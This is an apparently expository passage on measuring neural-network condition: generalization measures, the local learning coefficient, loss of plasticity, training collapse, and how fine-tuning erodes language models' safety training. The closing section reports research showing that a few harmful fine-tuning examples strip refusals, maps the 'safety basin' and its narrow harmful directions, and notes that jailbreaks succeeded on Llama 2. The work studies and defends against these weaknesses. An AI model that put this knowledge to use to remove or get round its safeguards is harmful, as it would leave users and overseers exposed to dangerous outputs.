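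### Sharpness, path norm and PAC-Bayes

Measuring a network's test loss requires data it wasn't trained on. Theorists have long looked for a number, computed from only the trained network and its training data, that predicts the generalization gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss. Researchers call such numbers generalization measures.

Sharpness is one candidate. If a network's loss barely changes when its weights shift a little, the network might also do better on data that differ a little from its training set. However, the plain definition can give different values for networks that compute the same function. In the two-weight network, weights of 1 and 2 give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 20. Both pairs reach the target of 2, but the curvature there equals a² + w², which is 5 for the first pair and about 400 for the second. A common correction, which measures how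 the loss responds to proportional changes in each weight, gives 8 for both.

Path norm measures the size of a network's weights. It is computed by multiplying the weights along each route from an input to the output, squaring each product, adding the squares and taking the square root. A network with two routes, whose products are 3 and 4, has a path norm of 5. Doubling the weights in one layer of a ReLU network and halving those in the next leaves the path norm unchanged.

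The PAC-Bayes measures come from a theorem about probabilities (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The theorist chooses a spread of possible weights before seeing the data, called the prior, and a second spread around the trained weights, called the posterior. In a common form, with probability 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((D + ln(2√n/δ))/2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, D measures how much the posterior differs from the prior, and both errors are averages over networks drawn from the posterior. If the prior and posterior are bell-shaped with the same width σ, D is the squared distance between their centers divided by 2σ². D is small when training has moved the weights little and the network still works with a lot of noise added to them, so it combines size with a kind of sharpness. With n = 50,000, D = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on test error is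 about 22 percentage points above the training error.

Bounds like this are often too loose to be useful as guarantees, so many researchers ask only whether networks with higher values have larger generalization gaps.

### What the large comparisons found

In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues computed more than 40 measures for over 10,000 trained networks. They scored each measure on how well it ranked networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, then averaged the results over the hyperparameters. A perfect ranking scores 1, and no relationship scores 0. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.360 for a PAC-Bayes measure that combines the size of the weights with their tolerance of noise. At that score, the measure correctly orders two networks that differ in one hyperparameter about 68% of the time.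 A similar measure based on the worst small change to the weights scored 0.398. Leaving out the size of the weights made little difference.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues published another large comparison in 2020. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) cite both studies as evidence that no single measure explains generalization under every change to training.

### A small change in training reverses the trend

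Zhang and Louis asked whether a measure stays steady when a network's performance does. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on 100 to 50,000 small pictures of clothing. They used two optimizers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and Adam, which are rules for turning errors into weight changes.

With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. Switching to Adam at the same learning rate lowered it to around 0.1, and it no longer rose or fell consistently. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought it back to between 100,000 and 1,000,000, and it fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error hardly changed between the three settings. A limit on path norm would be useless here, because networks with almost the same test error can have path norms a million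 times apart.

The measure also kept changing after the network classified every training picture correctly. It slowly declined under SGD but kept rising under Adam. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps scaling up the network's outputs even then.

They also proved that one can enlarge the weights of some networks without changing the network's output. Many networks contain normalization layers, which cancel the overall scale of the weights before them. Training such a network with an exponentially growing learning rate, and adjusting weight decay (which pulls the weights toward zero) to match, produces the same function at every step as an ordinary run. The weights are much larger, so any measure that grows with their size increases while the test error stays the same.

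The PAC-Bayes measure was much less sensitive to training settings, but it failed the sufficiency test. Zhang and Louis trained the same network on images of handwritten digits, images of clothing, and color photographs of objects such as animals and vehicles, which are the hardest to classify. The measure was nearly the same for all three datasets, although the test errors clearly differed.

Another PAC-Bayes measure, which depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, did better. It ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. But it does not depend on the weights that training produced, so two networks of the same design trained differently on the same data get the same value. Calculating it also relies on an approximation that excludes feature learning. The measure describes how well a network design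 suits a dataset and cannot show whether a particular network has gone wrong.

Zhang and Louis object to measures that change by orders of magnitude while the network's predictions and test error stay about the same. Some researchers would reply that the choice of optimizer affects generalization, so a good measure ought to respond to that choice. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the network's predictions change. They want anyone who proposes a new measure to report how it behaves under different training settings, on harder data, and after the network has fitted its training set.

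### Sixteen pairs of measures

The two measures from Jiang's study each combined sharpness and size in a fixed formula. Cheng and colleagues suspected that this lost information, so they kept the two numbers separate. Their rule was that a network both flatter and smaller than another should have a smaller generalization gap. They checked every pair of networks the rule applies to and counted how often it was wrong. Guessing would be wrong about half the time.

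They paired each of four sharpness measures with each of four size measures and tested the sixteen pairs on image classifiers. Two of the sharpness measures captured curvature at a point. The other two measured how much the loss rose when the weights changed substantially, with the noise set at half of each weight's size for the main results. The size measures included path norm, the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and the function norm, which measures how large the network's outputs are on a reference set of examples. Unlike the parameter norm, the function norm is the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

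The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions for three of the pairs, all of which measure sharpness as an average over directions. "No BN" means the network has no batch normalization, a step that standardizes the activations during training.

| Networks | Curvature at a point, parameter norm | Larger changes, parameter norm | Larger changes, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
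| VGG13 | 13.4 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| ResNet18, no BN | 49.5 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| VGG13, no BN | 61.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| WideResNet | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Vision transformer | 39.8 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| WideResNet, no BN | 51.0 | 40.0 | 31.3 |
| Several designs pooled | 65.6 | 29.9 | 2.1 |
| Several designs and optimizers pooled | 64.6 | 27.0 | 6.6 |

Measuring sharpness over larger changes helped in almost every case. The function norm mattered most when Cheng and colleagues pooled networks of different kinds, which is the closest they come to testing transfer. Path norm was less consistent. With the larger changes, 5.1 percent of its predictions were wrong for ResNet18 without batch normalization, 16.8 percent for VGG13, and 36.8 percent for several designs pooled together.

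These results are much better than those of 2019, but the two tests are not directly comparable. Cheng and colleagues leave out every pair in which one network is flatter and the other is smaller. Jiang's score included such pairs, but it compared only networks that differed in one hyperparameter. Ranking networks correctly is also not enough for a damage parameter, because an engineer has to know how large the gap will be. Cheng and colleagues tested how well the two measures predict its size by fitting the gap as a weighted sum of them. For the pair in the last column, the fit explained 88 percent of the variation when they pooled several designs, but only 32 percent when they also pooled optimizers.

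No pair of measures worked well for the WideResNet without batch normalization, and the cause is unknown. When J alone failed to predict fracture, engineers traced the failure to constraint and added Q to account for it. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better versions of the two measures would be enough or a third is missing. They also cannot tell whether the rule will hold for a set of networks before training and testing them.

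### The local learning coefficient

Curvature describes the shape of the loss landscape at one point. The local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, describes how much room there is around a solution. To define it, take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within some tolerance ε of the solution's loss, and measure the volume they fill. Then halve ε and measure again. The coefficient is

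λ = −log₂(volume at ε/2 ÷ volume at ε)

in the limit as ε goes to zero. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the quantity as the number of bits needed to specify weights that are half again closer to the best ones.

For two weights x and y with loss x² + y², the tolerated settings fill a disk of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. For an ordinary bowl with d weights, λ = d/2. If y has no effect on the loss, the tolerated settings form a strip of width 2√ε. Halving ε then shrinks the area by a factor of √2, so λ = ½. A low λ means the weights can move in many directions without much change in the loss.

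The two-weight network has such a direction, because one can raise a and lower w while keeping their product the same. The network's coefficient is ½ both at weights of 1 and 2 and at weights of 0.1 and 20, although the plain sharpness is 80 times greater at the second pair.

Researchers can't measure the volume directly in a real network, so they let the weights move randomly near the solution, with a pull that keeps them close, and estimate λ from the average rise in the loss. They have to choose the strength of the pull and the amount of noise.

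The coefficient λ matters in Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. Among solutions with the same loss, those with a lower λ become more probable as the data increase. If two solutions' coefficients differ by 1, the odds after 10,000 examples are about 10,000 to 1 in favor of the one with the lower λ, ignoring smaller terms. The hypothesis that ordinary training favors the same solutions has some support.

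### What the coefficient has tracked

Wang and Murfet tested the hypothesis on small networks that learned to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting. A network that counts gets all the omitted strings wrong, so its accuracy on them shows which rule it learned. With the original data, the average accuracy on these strings was 31 percent.

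Wang and Murfet measured how each kind of training string affected λ for the two solutions, then designed extra strings to change λ. One set contained strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding them raised λ for networks that check nesting and hardly changed it for networks that count. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell to 0.4 percent.

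Wang and Murfet designed a second set of strings to raise λ for counting. Instead, λ fell for both solutions, but much more for nesting. The networks shifted toward nesting, and their average accuracy rose to about 50 percent. In both experiments, the solution whose λ fell relative to the other became more common. The method for predicting how λ responds to new data, which would serve as a law of change, was right in the first experiment and wrong in the second. Wang and Murfet suspect it failed because it assumes tiny changes to the data and theirs were too large.

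They also used a related quantity, which measures how the room around part of a network responds to a change in the data, to control the formation of the circuit that completes "Mrs Dalloway." In a small language model, ignoring the training tokens that this quantity linked to the circuit almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while giving them four times the weight made it form sooner.

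These results do not make the coefficient a predictor of failure. In the first experiment, making the correct rule more complex relative to the wrong one led every network to learn the wrong one, so a low coefficient does not guarantee good behavior on new inputs. Researchers know of no value of λ at which a network starts to fail. The same weights also have different coefficients when measured on different data. The networks in these experiments were tiny compared with commercial language models.

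### What an average hides

Both kinds of parentheses network would have an average error close to zero on a test set without the omitted strings. Even when a test set includes the important cases, the average error may not reveal failures on them. Suppose a model gets 20,000 of a million questions wrong but answers all 1,000 questions about drug doses correctly. A newer model gets 18,000 wrong, including all 1,000 about doses. A scaling law might have accurately predicted this 10 percent drop in average error, even though the newer model is useless for questions about doses.

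An average over many questions is easier to predict than each answer separately because much of the detail cancels out, as it does in the end point of a long random walk. The 720-weight network suggests that predicting every answer could take many more numbers, since 15 were enough for three outputs but the complete function needed at least 480. A scaling law can therefore give a good estimate of a language model's loss without predicting whether the model will make up a paper and attribute it to Andrej Karpathy.

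The rate of wrong answers on a narrow set of questions is also an average, and it might follow a simple law of its own. But researchers have to identify the set before they can measure the rate. Wang and Murfet could identify theirs because they had chosen which strings to leave out.

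## Networks that lose the ability to learn, and training runs that collapse

A network can keep a low error on familiar data while becoming worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Of the ways a network can fail, it is the most similar to the wear of a mechanical part in use. After training on a series of tasks, a network learns the next one less well than a newly initialized network would in the same number of steps. This differs from forgetting, where a network loses old skills as it gains new ones.

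In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues published the standard demonstration that networks can lose the ability to learn. In one of their benchmarks, continual ImageNet, a network learns to distinguish two randomly chosen kinds of picture, then another two, and so on for thousands of tasks. Guessing would score 50 percent on each task. The tasks are about equally hard, so a fall in accuracy means the network is learning less well. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling reran the benchmark in *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026). Over the last 100 of 2,000 tasks, an ordinary network averaged 79.0 percent, and a network of the same basic design with batch normalization and weight decay averaged 88.8 percent.

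### What might measure the wear

The number of dormant units is the most direct candidate measure. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input receives no correction during training, so it stops learning and the network effectively shrinks. To find dormant units, researchers run a set of inputs through the network, average the size of each unit's activation, and divide by the average for its layer. A unit counts as dormant if the result is below a small threshold, often 0.01. For example, if a layer's four units average 0.002, 0.5, 1 and 2.498, the layer's average is 1, and only the unit at 0.002 is dormant.

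Growth in the parameter norm, also called the weight norm, may slow learning in networks with normalization layers, where a training step of a given size has less effect when the weights are large.

Effective rank measures how many independent directions a layer's activations really use. Researchers put the activations for many inputs in a table and compute its singular values, which give the strength of the activations along each direction. If pᵢ is each value's share of the total, then

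effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly everything lies along one direction.

Other candidates describe the loss landscape. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for each pair of weights, and its spectrum lists the curvature along each of the landscape's separate directions. Sharpness, which researchers have also tried as a predictor of test error, is the largest value in the spectrum. The neural tangent kernel also has a spectrum, but its entries are for pairs of inputs, and each measures how far a small training step on one input moves the output on the other.

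### Directions that learn too slowly

In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) explain why the spectrum should matter by analyzing a simplified network whose units never switch on or off. The network's error on a task splits into components, one for each direction in the kernel's spectrum. Each training step multiplies a component by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the kernel's value in that direction.

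With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a component with λ = 1 practically vanishes, while one with λ = 0.05 keeps 61 percent of its size. To shrink to 1 percent in that time, a component needs a λ of at least 0.46. This threshold follows from the learning rate and the number of steps, with no fitted constant. A higher learning rate would lower the threshold, but would also lower the 2/η limit on sharpness.

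Prakash and colleagues call the loss of values above the threshold spectral collapse. On continual ImageNet, an ordinary network's Hessian had a broad spread of positive values at the start of task 50 but only a few isolated ones by task 300. Networks that kept more large values at the start of a task tended to finish it with higher accuracy. The researchers measured the spectrum before training on the task, so this result is closer to a forecast than most in the field. But the network in the proof is much simpler than the ones in the experiment. The number of large values is also only part of the condition, because the error on the new task has to lie mostly in the fast directions.

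### Nearly full rank, and no learning

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) use that gap in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. Their task has n different inputs, and the network has to output 1 for one of them, −1 for another, and 0 for the rest. They prove that a network can have an effective rank of n − 2 (98 when n is 100) and still never improve on this task at any learning rate. Its output weights start at zero, and its hidden units respond identically to the two inputs with nonzero targets, so the corrections from those inputs cancel. A wide enough random network would very probably remove nearly all the error in one training step.

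The kernel's rank is just as misleading here. Neither rank depends on the labels, which are the new task's correct answers, so neither can show whether the network can learn that task. Wang and colleagues concede that the construction is stylized, but other researchers have found exceptions in trained networks. Clare Lyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that weight norm, dead units and feature rank did not correlate consistently with plasticity across settings. In 2024 Alex Lewandowski and colleagues built experiments in which dormancy, rank and weight norm could each mislead. In 2025 Gunbir Baveja and colleagues found that neither the Hessian's rank nor the gradient's size was enough by itself.

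Wang and colleagues propose an indicator that does use the labels, called optimization readiness:

readiness = (G²/L) × G²/(G² + V)

Here L is the loss on the new task, G is the length of the gradient (the list of the loss's slopes along each weight), and V is how much the gradient varies from one batch of examples to the next. If G = 2, L = 4 and V = 12, the slope term is 1, the noise term is 0.25, and the readiness is 0.25. For a smooth loss and a small enough step, the relative improvement in one step is provably at least a constant times the readiness.

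To test it, they saved small networks at intervals during long sequences of tasks. They then measured how often each indicator correctly predicted which of two saved networks would improve more on a new task. The regression networks had two hidden layers of five units. The others had three layers of 100 units and learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

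| Indicator | Regression, 1 step | Shuffled digits, 1 step | Shuffled digits, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.7 | 90.6 | 89.9 |
| Effective rank | 69.8 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| Rank of the kernel | 76.5 | not computed | not computed |
| Rank of the Hessian | 73.4 | 82.1 | 71.7 |
| Fraction of active units | 67.1 | 34.6 | 39.1 |

On the digits, the fraction of active units scored worse than the 50 expected from guessing, perhaps partly because the score counts ties as errors. Effective rank scored almost as well as readiness on the digits, although it ignores the labels, so the impossible task in the proof may be rare in practice.

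Computing readiness requires labeled data from the new task, so it cannot be done before that task exists. Ten examples were enough on the regression problem. Readiness resembles a brief trial of learning more than a measurement of the network's condition.

### A repair that left more dormant units

In the other benchmark that Robine and colleagues took from Dohare, a network starts with five kinds of picture and gets five more at a time, up to 100. The task keeps getting harder, so they compared each network with one trained from scratch at every stage. The networks trained from scratch averaged 76.6 percent over the last tasks.

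One of the treatments, ReDO, periodically resets dormant units, yet it ended with more of them than the untreated network (62.3 percent against 50.0). Its accuracy was also lower (72.7 percent against 74.4), so the result doesn't count against dormancy as an indicator. Another treatment, which shrinks the weights and adds a little noise, ended with 19.5 percent dormant units and 75.5 percent accuracy. The remaining methods had at most 5 percent dormant units, but their accuracy ranged from 76.6 to 78.0 percent. The share of dormant units could therefore be used to identify the bad networks but not to rank the good ones.

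The networks with the most dormant units had the smallest weight norms, because weight decay shrinks the weights of a unit that receives no corrections. A developer who treated large weights as a sign of damage would therefore have judged the worst networks healthiest. Effective rank distinguished the methods on continual ImageNet, where it was 92 for the untreated network and 257 to 333 for those with batch normalization and weight decay, but it did not order them consistently on the other benchmark.

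Robine and colleagues prefer the firing rate, the share of inputs for which a unit is active. A ReLU unit that fires on every input adds no nonlinearity, a fault that measuring dormancy does not detect. On continual ImageNet, ReDO nearly eliminated silent units, but most units then fired on 75 to 95 percent of inputs, and accuracy rose only from 79.0 to 81.7 percent.

Keeping every unit's firing rate near 50 percent gave the best accuracy on the growing set of pictures, 78.0 percent. But on continual ImageNet, the most accurate network scored 91.2 percent with firing rates spread across the whole range, and forcing its units toward 50 percent lowered its accuracy to 90.7 percent.

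### Language models that learn Vietnamese less well

Most of this evidence comes from small networks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the token embedding table. The models cycled through eight languages, training on 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each cycle, the researchers copied the model to serve the same purpose as the steel samples in a reactor vessel. They trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded it.

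Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, though larger models benefited from the other languages at first. The 5-million-weight model declined after the first cycle, but the 83-million-weight model declined only after the seventh. The changes were small. The largest model gained a little over 1.5 percent before it declined.

The researchers fitted a formula for the onset:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

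where P is the number of weights and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. A model with a billion weights would begin to decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Doubling the size delays the onset by only 77 percent. The fit is rough. For the 53-million-weight model it gives about 32 blocks, or four cycles, but that model kept improving until the seventh.

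Three of the smaller models also declined when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained them on a steady mixture of all eight languages, with no abrupt changes of language. The one with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens to become worse than it had been at its first Vietnamese test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

None of the internal indicators tracked the decline reliably. The average size of the weights grew in the 53-million-weight model while its learning improved. In the 106-million-weight model, it fell for twelve cycles while learning got worse. More than 95 percent of the units in one layer of the 53-million-weight model went dormant. But in the 12-million-weight model, which lost more of its ability to learn than the other two, dormancy stopped rising after the fifth cycle while the decline continued.

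The onset formula is the closest thing this field has to a law of change, but it includes no measurement of the network's condition. Using it is like estimating a vessel's embrittlement from its size and years in service.

### Runs that collapse

Performance can also drop suddenly during training and never recover. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, provoked such failures by disturbing training runs. They multiplied the learning rate by ten for ten steps, added noise to the weights, or reversed the sign of a tenth of the gradient. They tested language models with 124 million to 774 million weights, and programs that learn by trial and error to move simulated bodies. On one running task, a single spike in the learning rate permanently ruined the performance of a program trained with the PPO algorithm. Programs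 trained with two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, had done about as well before the spike and survived it.

To summarize the condition of a run, Zhang and colleagues track four quantities:

- how well the gradients from different batches agree in direction
- how much performance has varied recently
- the smoothed trend in performance
- a memory of recent training states

A small recurrent network condenses these and other training records into a short list of numbers, the summary state, and updates it at every step:

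next state = f(current state, new measurements)

The researchers fit f to undisturbed runs, so that it describes normal training. After a disturbance, they measure the farthest the state moves from its starting position within 500 steps. This distance averaged 3.2 after learning-rate spikes, 3.6 after noise in the weights, and 8.4 after reversed gradients. Only the runs with reversed gradients did not recover immediately. Zhang and colleagues report that in runs that collapsed, the state drifted before performance fell, with several of the measurements moving together. It is somewhat unclear which runs collapsed, because they define a collapse as a failure to recover but give the reversed-gradient runs a recovery time of 113 steps.

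They also say that this is not a forecast, because they knew which runs had collapsed and looked back from there. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 stretches of training end in collapse, and that the state drifts before all 10 but also in 50 others. Every collapse then has a warning, but only one warning in six precedes a collapse. To find the real proportion, someone would have to fix an alarm level in advance and apply it to new runs.

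The experimenters also caused the disturbances themselves, so the state may reflect the shock rather than the approach of failure. Agreement between gradients dropped immediately after every type of disturbance, including the types from which runs recovered. A damage parameter would have to predict, from the state before a shock, how large a shock the run could survive. Runs do seem to become less resistant as training proceeds, since disturbances in the first 10 to 30 percent of training were often recoverable, while those in the last third frequently caused permanent collapse. The study did not test whether the summary state tracks this decline.

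### Causes, symptoms and separate routes

Prakash and colleagues think the rival explanations for lost plasticity are aspects of spectral collapse. In their experiments, the remedies that preserved plasticity also kept the Hessian's spectrum broad, though each targeted something different. Their own remedy combines weight decay with a reward for high effective rank, and it worked on all four benchmarks. The reward for rank alone failed on all four, so low rank cannot be the whole cause. The spectrum could be the cause, or it could be a symptom that improves whenever the network does.

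Some of the evidence about causes depends on details of the setup. Prakash and colleagues found that weight decay alone failed on continual ImageNet, and that resetting little-used units failed on the growing set of pictures. Robine and colleagues got 88.6 percent on continual ImageNet with weight decay alone, close to the 88.8 percent with batch normalization added, and found that the resets matched a fresh network on the growing set. They applied the decay only to the weights, not the other adjustable numbers, and say the decay needed this to work well.

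If networks can lose the ability to learn in several ways, that would explain why no single indicator works everywhere. Units can become inactive or stay active constantly, weights can grow until training steps have little effect, and a network can lose a distinction that the next task needs. An indicator of one of these problems will miss the others. Cracks also open in different ways, but engineers can add up the energy that each mode releases. The nearest thing to a common measure for plasticity is the relative improvement on a new task in a fixed number of training steps.

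Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, propose a single measure, deviation from isometry, that bears on several of the ways a network loses the ability to learn. It measures how far a layer is from one in which every unit's list of weights has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. If W is the layer's table of weights and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the deviation is the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. For example, two perpendicular units with weights of length 1.2 and 0.8 have a deviation of 0.44² + 0.36², or about 0.32. They prove that a low deviation limits sharpness, keeps effective rank high and prevents dormancy. In the example, each unit's activity must lie between 0.52 and 1.91 times the layer's average.

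The guarantees on rank and dormancy hold only when the deviation is below 1. In a layer of 500 units, weights that are 2.5 percent too long are enough to push it above 1. The dormancy result also assumes that the inputs have a bell-shaped distribution. A network with a deviation above 1 may still learn well, so the deviation can be used to confirm that some layers are healthy, but it provides no threshold for damage. Resetting a network to the nearest weights with a deviation of about zero, before new data arrived, worked better than training without any reset on images, text and reinforcement learning.

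### What a combined indicator would have to predict

A number computed without the new task's labels cannot be sufficient for every task, because the two-input example will always be an exception. It might still predict a network's average improvement over a stated family of new tasks, after a stated number of steps, as a fraction of a fresh network's improvement. The Vietnamese test measures something similar for a single task. With a few dozen tasks, one unusual task would have little effect on the average.

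The limit could be the value of the indicator at which a network improves only half as much as a freshly initialized one. The kernel's threshold, the only one here with a theoretical basis, identifies which directions learn too slowly but not how many of them a network can lose without failing.

Transfer is a harder requirement, since effective rank and weight norm both behaved differently on two benchmarks in the same laboratory. Nobody has yet stated in advance which designs, optimizers and sizes an indicator should work for. A law of change would have to predict how much the indicator changes per billion tokens, so that developers could correct the prediction with measurements from the model itself, as reactor operators do with their samples.

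To test whether a combined indicator is sufficient, researchers could choose networks that have the same indicator value for different reasons: one with many dormant units, one with oversized weights, and one that is new but small. They would then train copies of each on the same unfamiliar tasks and compare how much they improve.

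## Fine-tuning that undoes safe behaviour

A little further training can undo a language model's safety training, whereas a network that has lost plasticity changes too little when it trains on new data. Developers fine-tune a language model to refuse dangerous requests, and they or their customers often fine-tune it again for another purpose. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. They note that fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken the safeguards.

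A measure of how close a model is to losing its safeguards would help developers decide which models they can safely train further. Researchers have tried to build one by perturbing the weights and recording when the model stops refusing, and by tracking how behavior changes in models trained on narrow sets of bad examples.

### The safety basin

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights each: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. The researchers picked a random direction, meaning one random number per weight, and scaled it so that a step of size 1 would be as large as the weights. They moved each model's weights along this direction, up to a step of 0.5 either way, and gave the model 80 harmful requests at each of 20 points. They measured the attack success rate, which is the percentage of requests that the model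 did not refuse.

Near the original weights the rate hardly changed, but beyond a certain distance it rose sharply, almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues call the flat region the safety basin, and found that it was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight one.

Their score, VISAGE, is an average margin:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate at step α), with α spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5

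The average excludes any point where the rate is 100. Suppose the rates at five points are 0, 0, 20, 60 and 100. Excluding the last point leaves margins of 100, 100, 80 and 40, so the score is 80. Peng and colleagues repeat the calculation over three random directions.

Taken literally, the formula measures the basin's depth but not its width. A model that refused everything out to a step of 0.1 and nothing beyond it would score 100, and so would one that refused everything out to 0.4 and nothing beyond. Real basins have sloping walls, so a wider one scores somewhat higher. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a further measure.

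### How well VISAGE ranked the risk

Llama 3 had the highest VISAGE score, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. On a longer list of 520 requests, the undisturbed models had attack success rates between 0.19 and 2.5 percent, so VISAGE separated models that were hard to distinguish by how often they refused.

Peng and colleagues checked the prediction on only two of the models, Llama 2 (score 85.3) and Vicuna (73.3). They fine-tuned both on the same small sets of harmful examples and measured the attack success rate (in percent) again.

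| Harmful examples | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| 50 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| 100 | 95.4 | 96.7 |

Llama 2 did better every time, as its score predicted. But a random guess would rank two models correctly half the time, and the refusal test before fine-tuning had already ranked them in this order. The gap was also at most four points, and both models had lost nearly all their safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and found that measured safety varied, often substantially, with sampling randomness, training length and dataset. Such variation could easily exceed four points.

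The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. When Peng and colleagues removed the default prompt from an earlier version of Mistral, its score fell from 74.1 to 20.8 with the same weights. With their own default prompts, the newer Mistral scored 82.0 and Vicuna 77.4. With Llama 2's prompt, the order reversed, and Vicuna scored 81.6 against Mistral's 73.7. (The paper gives two default scores for Vicuna, 73.3 and 77.4, without explaining the difference.)

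Part of the wall may also arise because Peng and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases. At a step of 0.5, Llama 2 produced gibberish, which contains no such phrases. But they found that the text stayed fluent up to a step of about 0.4, and a second model trained to classify harmful answers gave a similar basin, so the detection method cannot explain the whole effect.

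### A short way out

Two random directions in a space with n dimensions are almost perpendicular when n is large. On average, a step along one moves you only √(2/(πn)) as far along the other, which is about one part in 100,000 for 7 billion weights. The path of a fine-tuning run therefore hardly showed up when Peng and colleagues plotted it on random directions, so they used the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones instead. Along that line, each pass through the harmful data moved Llama 2 closer to the edge of the region where it behaves safely, and finally past it.

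In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how the basin's width differs between two directions. Their alignment direction runs from a model's weights before safety training to its weights afterward. Their harmful direction is the one in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights. The table shows the largest step at which each model stayed safe.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction |
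|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The basin is 13 to 67 times narrower in the harmful direction than in random directions. If both groups scaled their steps the same way, a random step of 0.5 moves Llama 2 only about 0.000005 in the harmful direction, roughly 2,000 times less than the model can tolerate. Testing any practical number of random directions would therefore not reveal the weakness.

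A steel plate can likewise be strong on average and have a crack facing the load. The K that opens the crack has its full value when the pull runs straight across it. At an angle θ from that direction, K is cos²θ times its full value, so it is zero when the pull runs along the crack. Because a plate has only two dimensions, an engineer who pulled it in random directions would still find the crack quickly. One pull in three falls within 30 degrees of the worst direction and produces at least three quarters of the full K. In 7 billion dimensions, practically every random pull would run along the crack.

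For Qwen2.5, Chen and colleagues established with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of random directions left the safety score unchanged at a certain step size. When they searched for the worst direction in the same kind of model, even the smallest step they plotted destroyed all the capabilities they measured. Ordinary fine-tuning fell between these extremes. An official update of Qwen2.5 stayed in the basin, while harmful fine-tuning quickly removed the refusals but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact.

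The dangerous directions must be a small part of the space perpendicular to the alignment direction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues sometimes describe the whole space as dangerous, but by their own measurements random directions are also nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and models tolerate large steps along them. Penalizing all movement away from the alignment direction still worked as a defense. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the penalty cut Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 17.6 to 4.0 percent, with no loss of accuracy on the task.

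Replacing the average with the worst case would not give a usable score. Chen and colleagues found a cliff in every model they tested, and the worst-case curves overlapped completely, so they cannot rank the models. The average does rank them but misses the danger that the worst case captures. The useful quantity is the distance to the cliff in the direction that a particular kind of data pushes the weights, which falls between the average and the worst case.

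That distance is closer than VISAGE to the load and resistance of fracture mechanics. If fine-tuning moved Llama 2 by 0.004 in the harmful direction, it would have used up about 40 percent of the tolerance. The tolerance is found by making copies of a model fail, and it varies threefold between the three models, so it has to be measured for each one. A different harmful dataset might also push the weights in a different direction. Nobody has a rule for how far a given set of examples will move the weights, so the measure has no law of change.

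Even a model in the middle of its basin can fail, because a user can attack it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the safeguards. Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreaks on Llama 2 without changing its weights, and four succeeded.

### Equal refusal rates, different histories

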